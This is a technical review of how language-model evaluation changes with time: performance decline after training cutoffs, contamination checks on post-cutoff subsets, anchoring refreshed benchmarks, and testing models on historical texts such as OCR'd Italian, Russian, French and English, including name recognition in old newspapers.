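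| Collection | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 | Control perplexity | Time-stratified perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |
| CustomNews (news) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |

The control is necessary because some months have longer or harder documents, which raise any model's perplexity. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared the two models month by month, and the older model fell further behind over the two years in all three collections. The same happened with German news, where the older model's perplexity was 15.2% higher than the control's overall. These percentages do not measure how fast language changes, because they also depend on the control. The increase was largest where the control had the most training text from the test period.

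The older model's performance declined fastest on proper nouns and numbers. Its perplexity was 110 on 287 words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words. Some of that gap would exist for any model, since names are hard to predict. Comparing repeated uses of these words within a document is more informative. Perplexity was 695 on the first occurrence. On the second, it was 76 if the first was still in the model's memory and 2,719 if it was not. The model could therefore predict an unfamiliar name much better after the text had introduced it, as long as the earlier occurrence was still in memory.

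The effect on other tasks depended on whether the model was given the necessary information. On questions about news articles from 2009, with the article supplied, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 0.47. But when the researchers asked who held various government offices in 2019, without supplying any text, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier.

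A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had 5.5% lower perplexity but became outdated at about the same rate. This is weak evidence about today's models, which are far larger than either. Updating the model helped more than enlarging it. When the researchers continued training the smaller model on the test documents in date order, scoring each document before training on it, the model's perplexity on scientific abstracts fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's.

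According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of old Polish, Luu and colleagues measured a similar loss in performance on eight tasks in 2022, and further pretraining on newer text recovered only part of it. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words. Among words that had appeared before a model's cutoff, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year the word had been in use, even after accounting for how often it occurred in a reference corpus. Models therefore know less about the period just before their cutoff, so scores should decline gradually around that date even without contamination.

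### Excess loss between years

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, used three collections of web text from Common Crawl, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on text from every year.

Their measure starts from the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Because some years' text is easier to predict than others', they subtract the loss of the model trained on the test year itself:

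excess loss = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

Suppose two models have the following losses (the numbers are invented):

| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| Trained on 2020 | 3.16 | 3.00 |

The text from 2020 is easier than the text from 2015, and a model trained on it reaches a loss of 3.00. The 2015 model reaches 3.12 on the same text, only 0.02 higher than its loss on text from 2015, but its excess loss is 3.12 − 3.00 = 0.12, which means a perplexity about 13% higher (e^0.12 ≈ 1.13). From 2020 to 2015, the excess loss is 3.16 − 3.10 = 0.06, or about 6%. By this measure, going forward in time was harder than going back, even though the raw loss was higher going back.

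In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. As in the invented example, it was also larger when the training year came before the test year, which is the case when a model is used on new text. One likely reason is that text from 2020 still mentions people and events from 2015, while text from 2015 can't mention what had not yet happened.

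Each year in this experiment is the year Common Crawl collected a page, which may have been written much earlier. These older pages make neighbouring years look more alike than they would if each year contained only text written in that year. Changes in how Common Crawl collects pages also create differences between years. When it widened its coverage in 2017, the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Excess loss therefore measures the difference between yearly samples of the web, and only part of that difference comes from changes in how people write or what they write about.

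### How scores change with the date of the test

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether old benchmark scores predict new ones. They ran 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, with tasks such as classifying patents and answering biomedical questions. Six of the 19 are Qwen3 models that they tested a second time with extended reasoning switched on. They scored each model by year and tried to predict the next year's score from the earlier ones. They did the same by month for the ten datasets with usable monthly dates, and for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems with published results for 28 models.

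The average prediction errors, in percentage points, were:

| Prediction | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Predicting with the latest score gave 35% less error than predicting with the historical average for yearly predictions, 20% less for monthly ones and 45% less on LiveCodeBench. For the 12 datasets, the yearly improvement is only about one percentage point, which matters mainly for choosing between models with similar scores. The improvement on LiveCodeBench is much larger in absolute terms. Many LiveCodeBench problems are older than the models' training cutoffs, so contamination could explain some of the change in scores. But when the researchers used only problems from after each model's cutoff, the latest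 score still gave 39% less error.

Scores don't always fall as the test material gets newer. On newer material, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower on SCIDOCA, where a model must identify which paper a passage cites, but higher on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news. SCIDOCA ends in 2025 and StreamingQA in 2020, so Sol's scores changed even though all the material predates its stated cutoff of February 2026. The tasks may have changed over time. In SCIDOCA, for example, the model chooses among all the papers that an article cites, so longer reference lists would make the task harder. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no visible decline on recent editions of the exams.

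Averaging over many years can also favour the wrong model. On a dataset of scientific paper titles, the historical average favoured Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years that the researchers tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning was the best model in ten of them. For single months, however, the historical average identified the best model more reliably than the latest score did. The latest score predicted monthly scores with 19.8% less error than the historical average, but this advantage shrank to 3.3% once the researchers removed the rises and falls that all 19 models shared. These shared movements probably reflect how hard each month's items happened to be.

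### The limits of a post-cutoff subset

Most researchers can't train their own models for each period, so they usually take a benchmark with dated items and evaluate a model on those from after its cutoff. This subset may be small, its items may be easier or harder than the older ones, and the cutoff may be ambiguous.

All three problems arise in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, for which Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic problems and mark the correct answer. Only 254 of the puzzles date from 1 May 2026 or later, and only 56 of those are among the 255 text puzzles on which the researchers compared nine models.

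All nine models did worse on the late puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points. With so few late puzzles, each difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Only three drops were more than twice their standard error: 24 points for Grok 4.7, 18 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the developers of Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5 give June 2026 as the cutoff, so both may have seen the late puzzles. Their drops more likely mean that the late puzzles are harder, at least for them.

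Sonnet 5 is the only model with a clear drop on puzzles from after its stated cutoff, but its scores were already falling on puzzles from before that date. In a separate, larger run, it solved 52.6% of puzzles from 2020 or earlier and 43.1% of those from 2021 to 2024. Sharma and colleagues do not treat the drops as a measure of contamination.

Developers also mean different things by "cutoff". Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, a monthly test of financial knowledge, note that Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its reliable knowledge extends to February 2025 and its training data to July 2025. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect false citations, uses the reliable-knowledge date for Claude models. A text from May 2025 would therefore count as new to Haiku 4.5, although it could be in the training data.

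When several models are compared on the same test, the safest subset contains only items dated after the latest of their training cutoffs. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, has such a subset for releases from July 2026 onwards. The subset contains 454 items across nine tasks, so the results for a single task are based on few items.

A drop after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination, even with a large subset and the right date. Zhang and Stadie (2026, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*) gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the outcomes, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models' knowledge being more out of date for questions further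 from the cutoff.

Such staleness should grow gradually, so they propose looking for a sudden change at the cutoff in a model's success rate relative to other models. They tested six possible dates on LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o's relative success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher before its own cutoff than after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points higher before its own. Neither model's relative rate changed significantly at the other five dates. This is much better evidence of contamination than a general decline, but the method needs many items close to the cutoff and a cutoff date accurate to within about a month.

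The absence of a drop doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems from physics and mathematics papers with known publication dates. Eight models scored on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs. But when three of the models had to fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff. With papers from an earlier benchmark and three other models, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

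Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting the material can hide a model's exposure to it. The drops on their own papers are small, but their explanation is plausible because remembering the exact wording helps a model fill in a blank. They also found that rewriting LiveCodeBench problems effectively removed the decline after the cutoff.

### Refreshing a test without losing comparability

A benchmark can keep its items newer than models' training data by adding new ones regularly. The puzzle website, for example, releases its data every quarter. But if a new model scores lower on this year's items than an old model did on last year's, the new items may be harder. Keeping the composition of the test fixed removes some of this difference in difficulty. Each monthly set in FinCutBench has 200 multiple-choice questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with 50 on each of four kinds of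 financial information.

When researchers can't choose the mix of test cases, they can still check how similar the cases from before and after the cutoff are. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tests whether models can repair crashes in an operating system's kernel. Of the 46 parts of the system with bugs from before the cutoff, 38 also had bugs from after it. Repairs of one to five lines made up 42% of the earlier cases and 47% of the later ones.

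Two sets with the same composition can still differ in difficulty, so it helps to run an older model on both. Li and colleagues asked several models to recall companies' quarterly earnings and counted answers close to the true figure as right. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 87.3% of results published before its knowledge declined and 31.3% of later ones, a drop of 56.0 points. The older Qwen2.5-72B fell by 9.3 points on the same questions, so harder questions probably don't explain the other 46.7 points of Sol's drop. Claude Haiku 5.5 fell by 10.7 points, but Qwen2.5-72B fell by 10.0 on Haiku's questions, so almost all of Haiku's drop could be due to harder questions.

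An older model is useful for this only if it scores well above chance. On FinCutBench's four-option questions, the older Qwen2.5 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores could hardly fall if the questions became harder. Zhang and Stadie found that a weak comparison model can make contamination seem larger than it is. Downloadable weights also help, because a company may change or withdraw a model it offers only as a service.

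The older model's results can also put two versions of a test on a common scale. In an invented example, the older model gets 75% of last year's items right and 60% of this year's. Its odds of a right answer halve, from 3 on the old items to 1.5 on the new ones. If a new model gets 80% of the new items right, its odds are 4, so its expected odds on the old items are 8, or about 89% right. Comparing its 80% on this year's test with the older model's 75% on last year's would greatly understate the improvement.

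This calculation assumes that the new items halve the odds for every model, and results from one older model aren't enough to confirm that. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked a similar assumption for a test by the research organisation METR. The test estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. After METR revised the test, Costa compared seven systems' results on both versions. A system with twice another's time horizon on the old version had, on average, about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, so no single conversion factor fits all seven. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. Deliberately choosing systems from across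 the range of old scores could change that number considerably.

Researchers can also carry some items over from one version to the next. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational testing uses either common items or common test-takers as "anchors" to link versions of a test. Good anchor items are neither trivial nor impossible. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item only if at least one model in its reference group succeeds on it between 20% and 80% of the time. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes anchors whose difficulty it can't estimate reliably before linking successive versions of a test.

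In tests of new text, anchor items get older with every version and may end up in the training data of later models. Keeping them unpublished reduces this risk. If older models do about equally well on the anchors and the new items, but recent models do much better on the anchors, the anchors have probably leaked.

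## Testing on text from earlier centuries

A language model can have trouble with an old text for several unrelated reasons. The transcription may contain OCR errors, the spelling may be unfamiliar, the vocabulary and grammar may have changed, and the work may be too obscure to have appeared in the training data. Spelling in late medieval English varied so much that an atlas cited in *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) records 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and over 500 of "through". Age is not a difficulty in itself, since the models that *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) trained from scratch on a single period predicted both older and newer text less well than text from their own period.

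### Four versions of one text

Researchers can separate the first three causes by testing a model on several versions of the same passage. The clean transcription below is a line from *Don Quixote* that means roughly "my master doesn't leave me even a mouthful". The other three versions are invented.

| Version | Text | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw OCR | No me dcxa mi amo ni vn bocado | |
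| Clean transcription | No me dexa mi amo ni vn bocado | Transcription errors |
| Modern spelling | No me deja mi amo ni un bocado | Old spelling |
| Modern wording | Mi amo no me deja ni un bocado | Old vocabulary and grammar |

The difference in score between neighbouring rows estimates the effect of one cause. These estimates can depend on the order of the steps, because a model may handle an old spelling or an OCR error but not both in the same word. Estimating the effect of a work's fame requires a separate comparison between a well-known work and an obscure one from the same decade and genre.

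### What transcription errors cost

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari et al., 2025) compared how well language models answer questions about historical texts when given corrected transcriptions or raw OCR. One model wrote questions about the corrected transcriptions, and six others answered them from either version. The most reliable comparison uses 513 questions about 83 English passages corrected by hand. Gemma 2 27B's responses contained the expected answer 58.1% of the time with the corrected passage and 46.2% with the raw OCR.

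Some of this loss comes from the scoring. The expected answers use the corrected spelling, so a model that finds the right name but copies it with an OCR error gets no credit. In one German example, the model's answer repeats "Bürgermeistet" from the raw text instead of "Bürgermeister" (mayor). The study's German results are of little use for measuring the effect of OCR errors, because the supposedly corrected German text is also full of them. A native speaker rated the German answers an average of 1.59 out of 5 for correctness.

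A language model can't be relied on to produce the clean version. When Gemma corrected the English passages before answering, the share of responses containing the expected answer fell further, to 43.1%, although exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), every pipeline did worse overall with such a correction step, perhaps partly because the models modernised old spellings.

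Models can also err in the opposite direction. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, asked twelve models to transcribe scans of 18th-century Russian books. In 59% of the files, GPT-4o inserted letters that Russian printers had stopped using by then. Machine transcription can therefore make a text look newer or older than it is, which makes it hard to separate the effects of transcription from those of spelling.

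### Historical Italian and Russian

*How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) compares original sentences with modernised versions in three collections. The first has 732 sentences from five Italian books dated 1610 to 1689, and the second has 374 from Russian books dated 1752 to 1801. The third comes from the 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's *I promessi sposi*. It serves as a high-exposure control because it is one of the most famous Italian novels and was very probably in the model's training data. All reported perplexities come from Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model by current standards.

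| | Extra tokens in the original | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, modernised | Average ratio | Rise in total surprise (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, 17th century | 27.5% | 115.5 | 51.8 | 2.42 | 53% |
| Russian, 18th century | 25.1% or 36.3% | 38.2 | 36.7 | 1.25 | 26% |
| Manzoni | about 0% | 41.5 | 26.6 | 1.70 | 14% |

The extra tokens arise because a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, works best on the spellings that were most common in its training text. The two Russian figures come from Qwen's and OpenAI's tokenisers, and the Italian one from OpenAI's. OpenAI's tokeniser has no tokens for some obsolete Russian letters, so it encodes them as separate bytes. In the Italian books, replacing the long s with a modern one removes about 79% of the extra tokens. The tokeniser has a token for the long s, but the letter was rare inside words in the training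 text, so the tokeniser cuts words containing it into small pieces.

Levchenko concludes that token cost is a poor guide to difficulty, since Italian and Russian have similar token costs but very different perplexity ratios. Levchenko suggests this is because the Russian text differs from modern Russian mainly in spelling, while the Italian text also has unfamiliar vocabulary and Latin-influenced grammar.

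Each ratio is an average of the ratios for individual sentences, which exaggerates small differences. If the old version of one sentence is twice as surprising as the modern version and the old version of another is half as surprising, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the two differences cancel out. For Russian, the ratio of the average perplexities is only 1.04.

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures surprise per token, and the original versions have more tokens. Many of the extra tokens are probably easy to predict, because few continuations are possible after the first piece of an obsolete letter. These tokens lower the average surprise per token, although they add to the total. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) found a similar dependence on the unit of text. When the researchers switched from word pieces to single characters, German remained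 the hardest language, but almost all the others changed rank.

For two versions of the same sentences, it is fairer to compare the total:

total surprise = number of tokens × ln(perplexity)

For Russian, this gives 7,892 × ln 38.2 ≈ 28,700 for the originals and 6,311 × ln 36.7 ≈ 22,700 for the modern versions, so the total for the originals is 26% higher. The last column of the table shows the results for all three collections. They are rough because they use average perplexities and, for Italian, token counts from a different tokeniser. The contrast between Italian and Russian remains but is smaller. Manzoni's novel looked harder than the Russian books by the average ratio but now looks easiest, as expected for a famous book in nearly modern spelling.

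### Spelling or wording?

Levchenko also made an intermediate version of the hardest Italian book, an academic work from 1687, by correcting only the long s. This raised average perplexity from 174.8 to 194.0, whereas full modernisation lowered it to 53.4. Levchenko takes this as a sign that vocabulary and grammar matter more than spelling, and suggests that the partly modernised text is harder for the model to predict because it no longer looks consistently old.

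The change in the number of tokens is a simpler explanation. Correcting the long s removes roughly a sixth of this book's tokens but raises surprise per token by only about 2% (from ln 174.8 to ln 194.0), so total surprise falls by about 16%. That is more than a third of the reduction from full modernisation. Wording probably still accounts for most of the difficulty, but this test doesn't show that spelling is unimportant.

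GPT-5-mini wrote the modern Italian versions, and Levchenko checked them for meaning. Text from a language model tends to be unusually predictable. When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote 496 English news articles for *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), the average surprise per token fell from 2.952 to 2.755. In natural logarithms, the human originals therefore had about 1.2 times the perplexity of the rewrites, even though both versions came from the same period. If the same factor applied to Italian, it would reduce the 17th-century ratio from 2.42 to about 2.0 and Manzoni's from 1.70 to about 1.4. Levchenko does not explain how the modern Russian versions were made, so part of the contrast between the languages may come from differences in how the texts were modernised.

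Modern versions written by people would avoid this problem. *Targum* (2026) is a corpus of New Testament translations from different centuries, so it can be used to vary the period while keeping the content almost the same. But the New Testament is even more famous than Manzoni's work, so models are probably more likely to have seen it in training.

Levchenko also argues that genre matters more than date, because the 1687 book has a ratio of 3.22 and a book of descriptive portraits from 1689 has only 1.81. But there is only one book per genre, so the difference could instead come from the author, the printer or the scan. Individual sentences also have a large effect on a book's average. The hardest sentence in the 1687 book is a fragment that ends at an abbreviation, apparently because the software treated the full stop as the end of a sentence. Its perplexity of 2,697.5 contributes about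 36 points to the book's average of 174.8, if that average covers all 75 sentences.

### What the famous novel shows

Levchenko concludes from the Manzoni results that famous works make historical language look easier than it is. This is plausible, but the novel also differs from the 17th-century books in date, spelling and genre. A model that had memorised the novel should predict the original wording better than a paraphrase it had never seen, but Qwen predicted it worse. The model may be too small to have memorised much of the novel, or it may need more than one sentence to recall the rest. A better test of the effect of fame would add a little-known Italian novel from the 1840s, prepared in the same way.

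### A date label in the prompt

Levchenko then put a short label before each historical sentence, such as the Italian for "The following is an Italian text from the 17th century". The labels cut perplexity by an average of 58% for the Italian books and 17% for the Russian ones. Levchenko recommends them as a free way for libraries to adapt models to old documents.

The Italian reduction is suspiciously large. It would lower the average perplexity from 115.5 to about 49, below the 51.8 of the modern versions without a label. Knowing the century shouldn't make old Italian easier to predict than modern Italian. The label also identifies the language and provides context before an isolated sentence, whose first words are hard to predict. To measure the effect of the date, an experiment would need to add labels to the modern sentences too, and test labels with the wrong century or no century.

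A drop in perplexity may also bring little practical benefit. In Levchenko's earlier study of Russian scans, detailed Russian prompts about the book and its spelling lowered the character error rate by at most about two percentage points, and similar English prompts sometimes raised it.

### Similar embeddings do not prove understanding

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings. Levchenko compared the embeddings of each original sentence and its modern version by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. The 17th-century Italian pairs had an average similarity between 0.85 and 0.94 with three models, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for random pairs. Levchenko concludes that libraries can safely use such models to search historical collections.

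Random pairs are too easy a comparison because an old sentence and its modern version share a topic, names and many words. Their embeddings could be similar even if the model missed a negation or confused who did what to whom. A search engine has to rank the right passage above others on the same topic. *Matching Meaning at Scale* (2026), which searched 18th-century books for John Locke's ideas, found that its search system sometimes ranked foreign-language passages highly because they shared the query's topic, even though they didn't express the same idea. Latin passages appeared only among the failed matches. In an example from *Reading Beyond OCR Noise* (2026), several embedding models, including some of the best known, returned unrelated records for a Punjabi query to a legislative archive.

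A direct test of search is not much harder to build. *Adapting Multilingual Embedding Models to Historical Luxembourgish* (2025) provides more than 2,000 sentences from old newspapers with translations into each of three languages. A model has to find the matching sentence among the others. The same design would work with Levchenko's pairs.

### Accuracy from century to century

Tasks with right answers give a clearer picture of what a model can do with old text. Gladstone, Fang and Stewart (2025), in *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs*, tested two French taggers on literary texts from the 16th to the 20th century. A tagger assigns each word a part of speech and a lemma, its dictionary form. One tagger was a standard tool for modern French. The other had learned from historical sentences that GPT-4o had labelled, out of a collection of 11,000 per century.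 The percentages of right answers were:

| Century | Part of speech, modern tagger | Part of speech, historical tagger | Lemma, modern tagger | Lemma, historical tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 89.4 | 95.5 | 79.5 | 93.4 |
| 17th | 93.0 | 96.1 | 84.2 | 96.4 |
| 18th | 93.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 97.8 |
| 19th | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| 20th | 92.8 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 |

The modern tagger's accuracy on lemmas is 16.5 points lower for 16th-century text than for 20th-century text, but its accuracy on parts of speech is only 3.5 points lower. This suggests that spelling causes much of the trouble. A tagger can often recognise a verb from its position in the sentence, but to find the lemma it must connect the old spelling with a modern word. The instructions to GPT-4o specified lemmas in modern form, so a tagger that kept the old spelling would count as wrong.

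Each row covers only 20 sentences (631 to 762 tokens). Even if the tokens were independent, the 3.5-point difference would have a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 6.4 points, and clustering within sentences would widen it. The decline in lemma accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4o's own labels show no such decline. Without any worked examples, it got 98.2% of the 16th-century lemmas and 97.1% of the 20th-century ones right. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers instead of labelling the sentences independently, and a checker can easily accept a doubtful answer.

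Newer models also do well on earlier forms of English. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on nine tasks, though not every model on every task. One of the best results was 98.7% for lemmas in Old English homilies, where the prompt included grammatical information and a program checked the answers against a dictionary. Another was over 99% for telling apart Middle English nouns with confusing spellings, a task on which a professor of Middle English scored 99%.

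The best model modernised the spelling of English texts from 1500 to 1650 with 98.0% accuracy. Of the 7,489 tokens, 5,548 needed no change, so a program that changed nothing would score 74%. Even if all the best model's errors were among the other 1,941 tokens, it would have got about 92% of those right.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between writers from the same period. In 18th-century letters, an older tagging program labelled only 77.4% of the parts of speech correctly in a letter by a lower-class woman, compared with about 94% across all the letters. The best current model scored 96.3% on the same letter, close to its overall 97%. Very high accuracy on historical text is possible, at least in English, and the perplexity of a model with 1.5 billion parameters does not predict it well. But these results come from the best of many runs, and smaller models can still fail. One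 with 27 billion parameters correctly identified only 61% of ambiguous Old English nouns as singular or plural.

### Finding Latin in English books

Models may also get high scores with less understanding than the scores suggest. In *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models*, Wu, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave models no worked examples and asked them to extract any Latin from 724 pages of 18th-century British books. The best F1 was 98.8 for deciding whether a page contained Latin and 87.0 for finding the individual Latin words.

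A baseline for the first figure is to answer "yes" for every page. Since 594 pages contain Latin and 130 do not, this gives a precision of 82%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 90.1. Some language models scored below this F1. Lingua, a statistical program that recognises languages from short sequences of letters, scored 92.6, but it wrongly found Latin on 72% of the pages without any. It did better on individual words, with an F1 of 77.1.

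Most pages in a real collection contain no Latin, so false alarms matter far more there than in the test. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 99.8% of the pages that contained Latin and 22.3% of those that didn't. At those rates, if only 50 of 1,000 pages contained Latin, the model would flag all 50 and about 212 others. Its precision would be 19%, compared with 95% in the test. Precision on a real collection could be higher, because the test's Latin-free pages may be unusually confusing.

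The sample probably also favours well-known passages. Wu and colleagues found the pages through a database of text that appears in more than one book, choosing cases where one of the books was in Latin. An often-quoted line of Virgil is more likely to end up in this sample than a clergyman's private Latin note, and a model is more likely to have seen the Virgil in training.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on vocabulary and the look of paragraphs more than on understanding. Their main evidence is the best average F1 of only 21.0% on a harder task, in which models also had to sort the Latin into twelve uses, such as quotations, legal phrases and marginal notes. But the average gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, the best model was given the text without the page layout, and there is no human score for comparison.

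The errors on the original task are more convincing evidence. The language models easily found long Latin passages but missed short ones, as did Lingua, which has no understanding of text. The language models also tended to mark Roman names and abbreviations such as "etc." as Latin. Someone who can't read Latin would make similar mistakes but could still do well on the test.

Raw OCR lowered DeepSeek-R1's F1 from 87.0 to 72.3 for individual words, but only from 97.5 to 96.7 for whole pages. The model still detected the Latin, so much of the word-level drop may come from copying garbled words, as in the question-answering study.

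### Choosing the sample

A test of historical text should include both famous and obscure works, matched by decade and genre so that a difference in results is not due to age or subject. Unpublished sources are best for the obscure works. For the earlier Russian study, Levchenko used 1,029 previously untranscribed pages from 428 books in a limited-access library collection.

Genres should be balanced within each period. Tichý and colleagues' spelling test has one text for each combination of three periods and five genres, including sermons, official documents and private letters. Several texts per combination would be better, because evaluators can't separate the effect of the genre from that of the individual text when they have only one.

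Researchers should record each scan's resolution, typeface and OCR error rate, and report scores for good and bad pages separately. Levchenko excluded images below 150 pixels per inch, which is sensible for a study of spelling, but results will probably be worse for an archive with many poor scans.

Researchers need a clean transcription that keeps the old spelling for at least a random subset of pages. One expert transcribed the Russian pages by correcting a program's output, and a second person checked 500 lines and agreed on 99.93% of the characters. From this subset, researchers can produce the other versions of the text and measure how much each cause contributes, without transcribing the whole collection by hand.

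Evaluators should also publish the rules they use to change spelling. According to *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026), the organisers of a well-known test of how word meanings change never released theirs. In the older part of the German data, "Lyzeum" (a type of school) appears under its old spelling, "Lyceum", so a program that compares the two periods may treat the two spellings as different words.

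## Prompting and scoring: recognising names in historical texts, 2022 to 2026

Studies of name recognition between 2022 and 2026 show that prompt wording and scoring rules can strongly affect transfer results. Much of the data comes from HIPE ("Identifying Historical People, Places and other Entities"), a series of contests that began in 2020. HIPE also supplies a scoring program, which the organisers of a Latin contest adopted in 2026.

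### T0 on newspapers from 1790 to 1950

In 2022, De Toni and colleagues tested T0++, a version of T0, on newspapers from HIPE-2020. Its developers had trained it on 55 datasets, all rewritten as prompts, covering 11 kinds of task, none of which was name recognition. The test set contained 69 English documents (about 26,000 tokens), 136 German documents (about 119,000) and 139 French documents (about 142,000). It had no English documents from 1850 to 1870.

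The researchers gave T0 one sentence at a time and asked a separate question for each type of name. For people, the question was "In input, what are the names of person? Separate answers with commas." For products, they asked for "the names of media or doctrine". A program then kept only the answers that occurred in the sentence. If T0 had given the same word as both a person and a place, they would have asked it to choose in a further prompt.

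The program never got that far, because none of the answers counted as correct under exact matching. De Toni and colleagues describe three problems:

- T0 never gave an empty answer, even when the sentence contained no name of the type in question. For more than 55% of the product questions, it simply returned the word "media" or "doctrine".
- T0 corrected OCR errors. If the newspaper text has "Bcrlin" and the model answers "Berlin", the two strings don't match.
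- T0 sometimes translated French and German words into English.

Only the first problem is a failure to recognise names. A model that turns "Bcrlin" into "Berlin" has probably recognised the name, but exact matching counts its answer as wrong.

A model that never gives an empty answer will have low precision, because most sentences contain no name of a given type. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences mention one person each and the rest mention none. A model that gives one answer per sentence and finds all 20 people has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33. The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour, since it is worded as if there are always names to find and gives no way to answer that there are none.

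### Matching answers by edit distance

To give T0 credit for near misses, De Toni and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. They divided it by the length of the longer string:

normalised distance = number of edits / length of the longer string

The result is 0 for identical strings and 1 for strings with nothing in common. They tried six thresholds from 0 to 0.5 and chose 0.4 for their main analysis. These invented examples show what such a threshold accepts:

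| In the newspaper | Model's answer | Edits | Normalised distance | Accepted at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bcrlin | Berlin | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 | Yes |
| Berlin | Bern | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Yes |
| 1848 | 1849 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | Yes |
| Londres | London | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 | No |

The rule accepts a corrected OCR error, but it also accepts the wrong city or the wrong year and rejects a correct translation. In the study, recall for dates rose more than for any other type as the threshold increased, because dates share a fixed format.

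De Toni and colleagues chose a matching threshold of 0.4 after inspecting the dataset on which they scored the model. A looser threshold can only add matches, so choosing it on the test data makes the scores less trustworthy. When they repeated the experiment on the official HIPE-2020 test sets, recall reached 1.0 for some combinations of language, entity type and period, which they rightly attribute to the threshold rather than the model.

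De Toni and colleagues count T0's closest answer to each correct name as the hit, so a model that lists many words has more chances to come close. They also define a false negative as an answer further from the correct name than the hit, whereas the usual definition is a name that the model missed. Their precision, recall and F1 are therefore not comparable with scores from the HIPE contest.

The best fuzzy F1 scores in that contest were 0.806 for English, 0.878 for German and 0.921 for French. T0 scored lower in all three languages despite the lenient matching, but the study can't show how large the real gap was.

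### The missing English advantage

De Toni and colleagues expected T0 to do better in English because English makes up most of its training data, but its precision in English was not clearly higher than in German and French. This does not show that T0 transfers across languages without loss, because the newspapers differ in more than language, the English sample is small, and many names are the same in all three languages. French and German were also not entirely new to T0, since Blevins and Zettlemoyer found other languages in the training corpus of T5, the model T0 is based on.

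In English, precision for people and places was higher in newspapers published after 1850. In the other languages it was stable or declined, as with places in German. Since each 20-year period has at most 15 English documents, the English trend could easily come from a few unusual pages.

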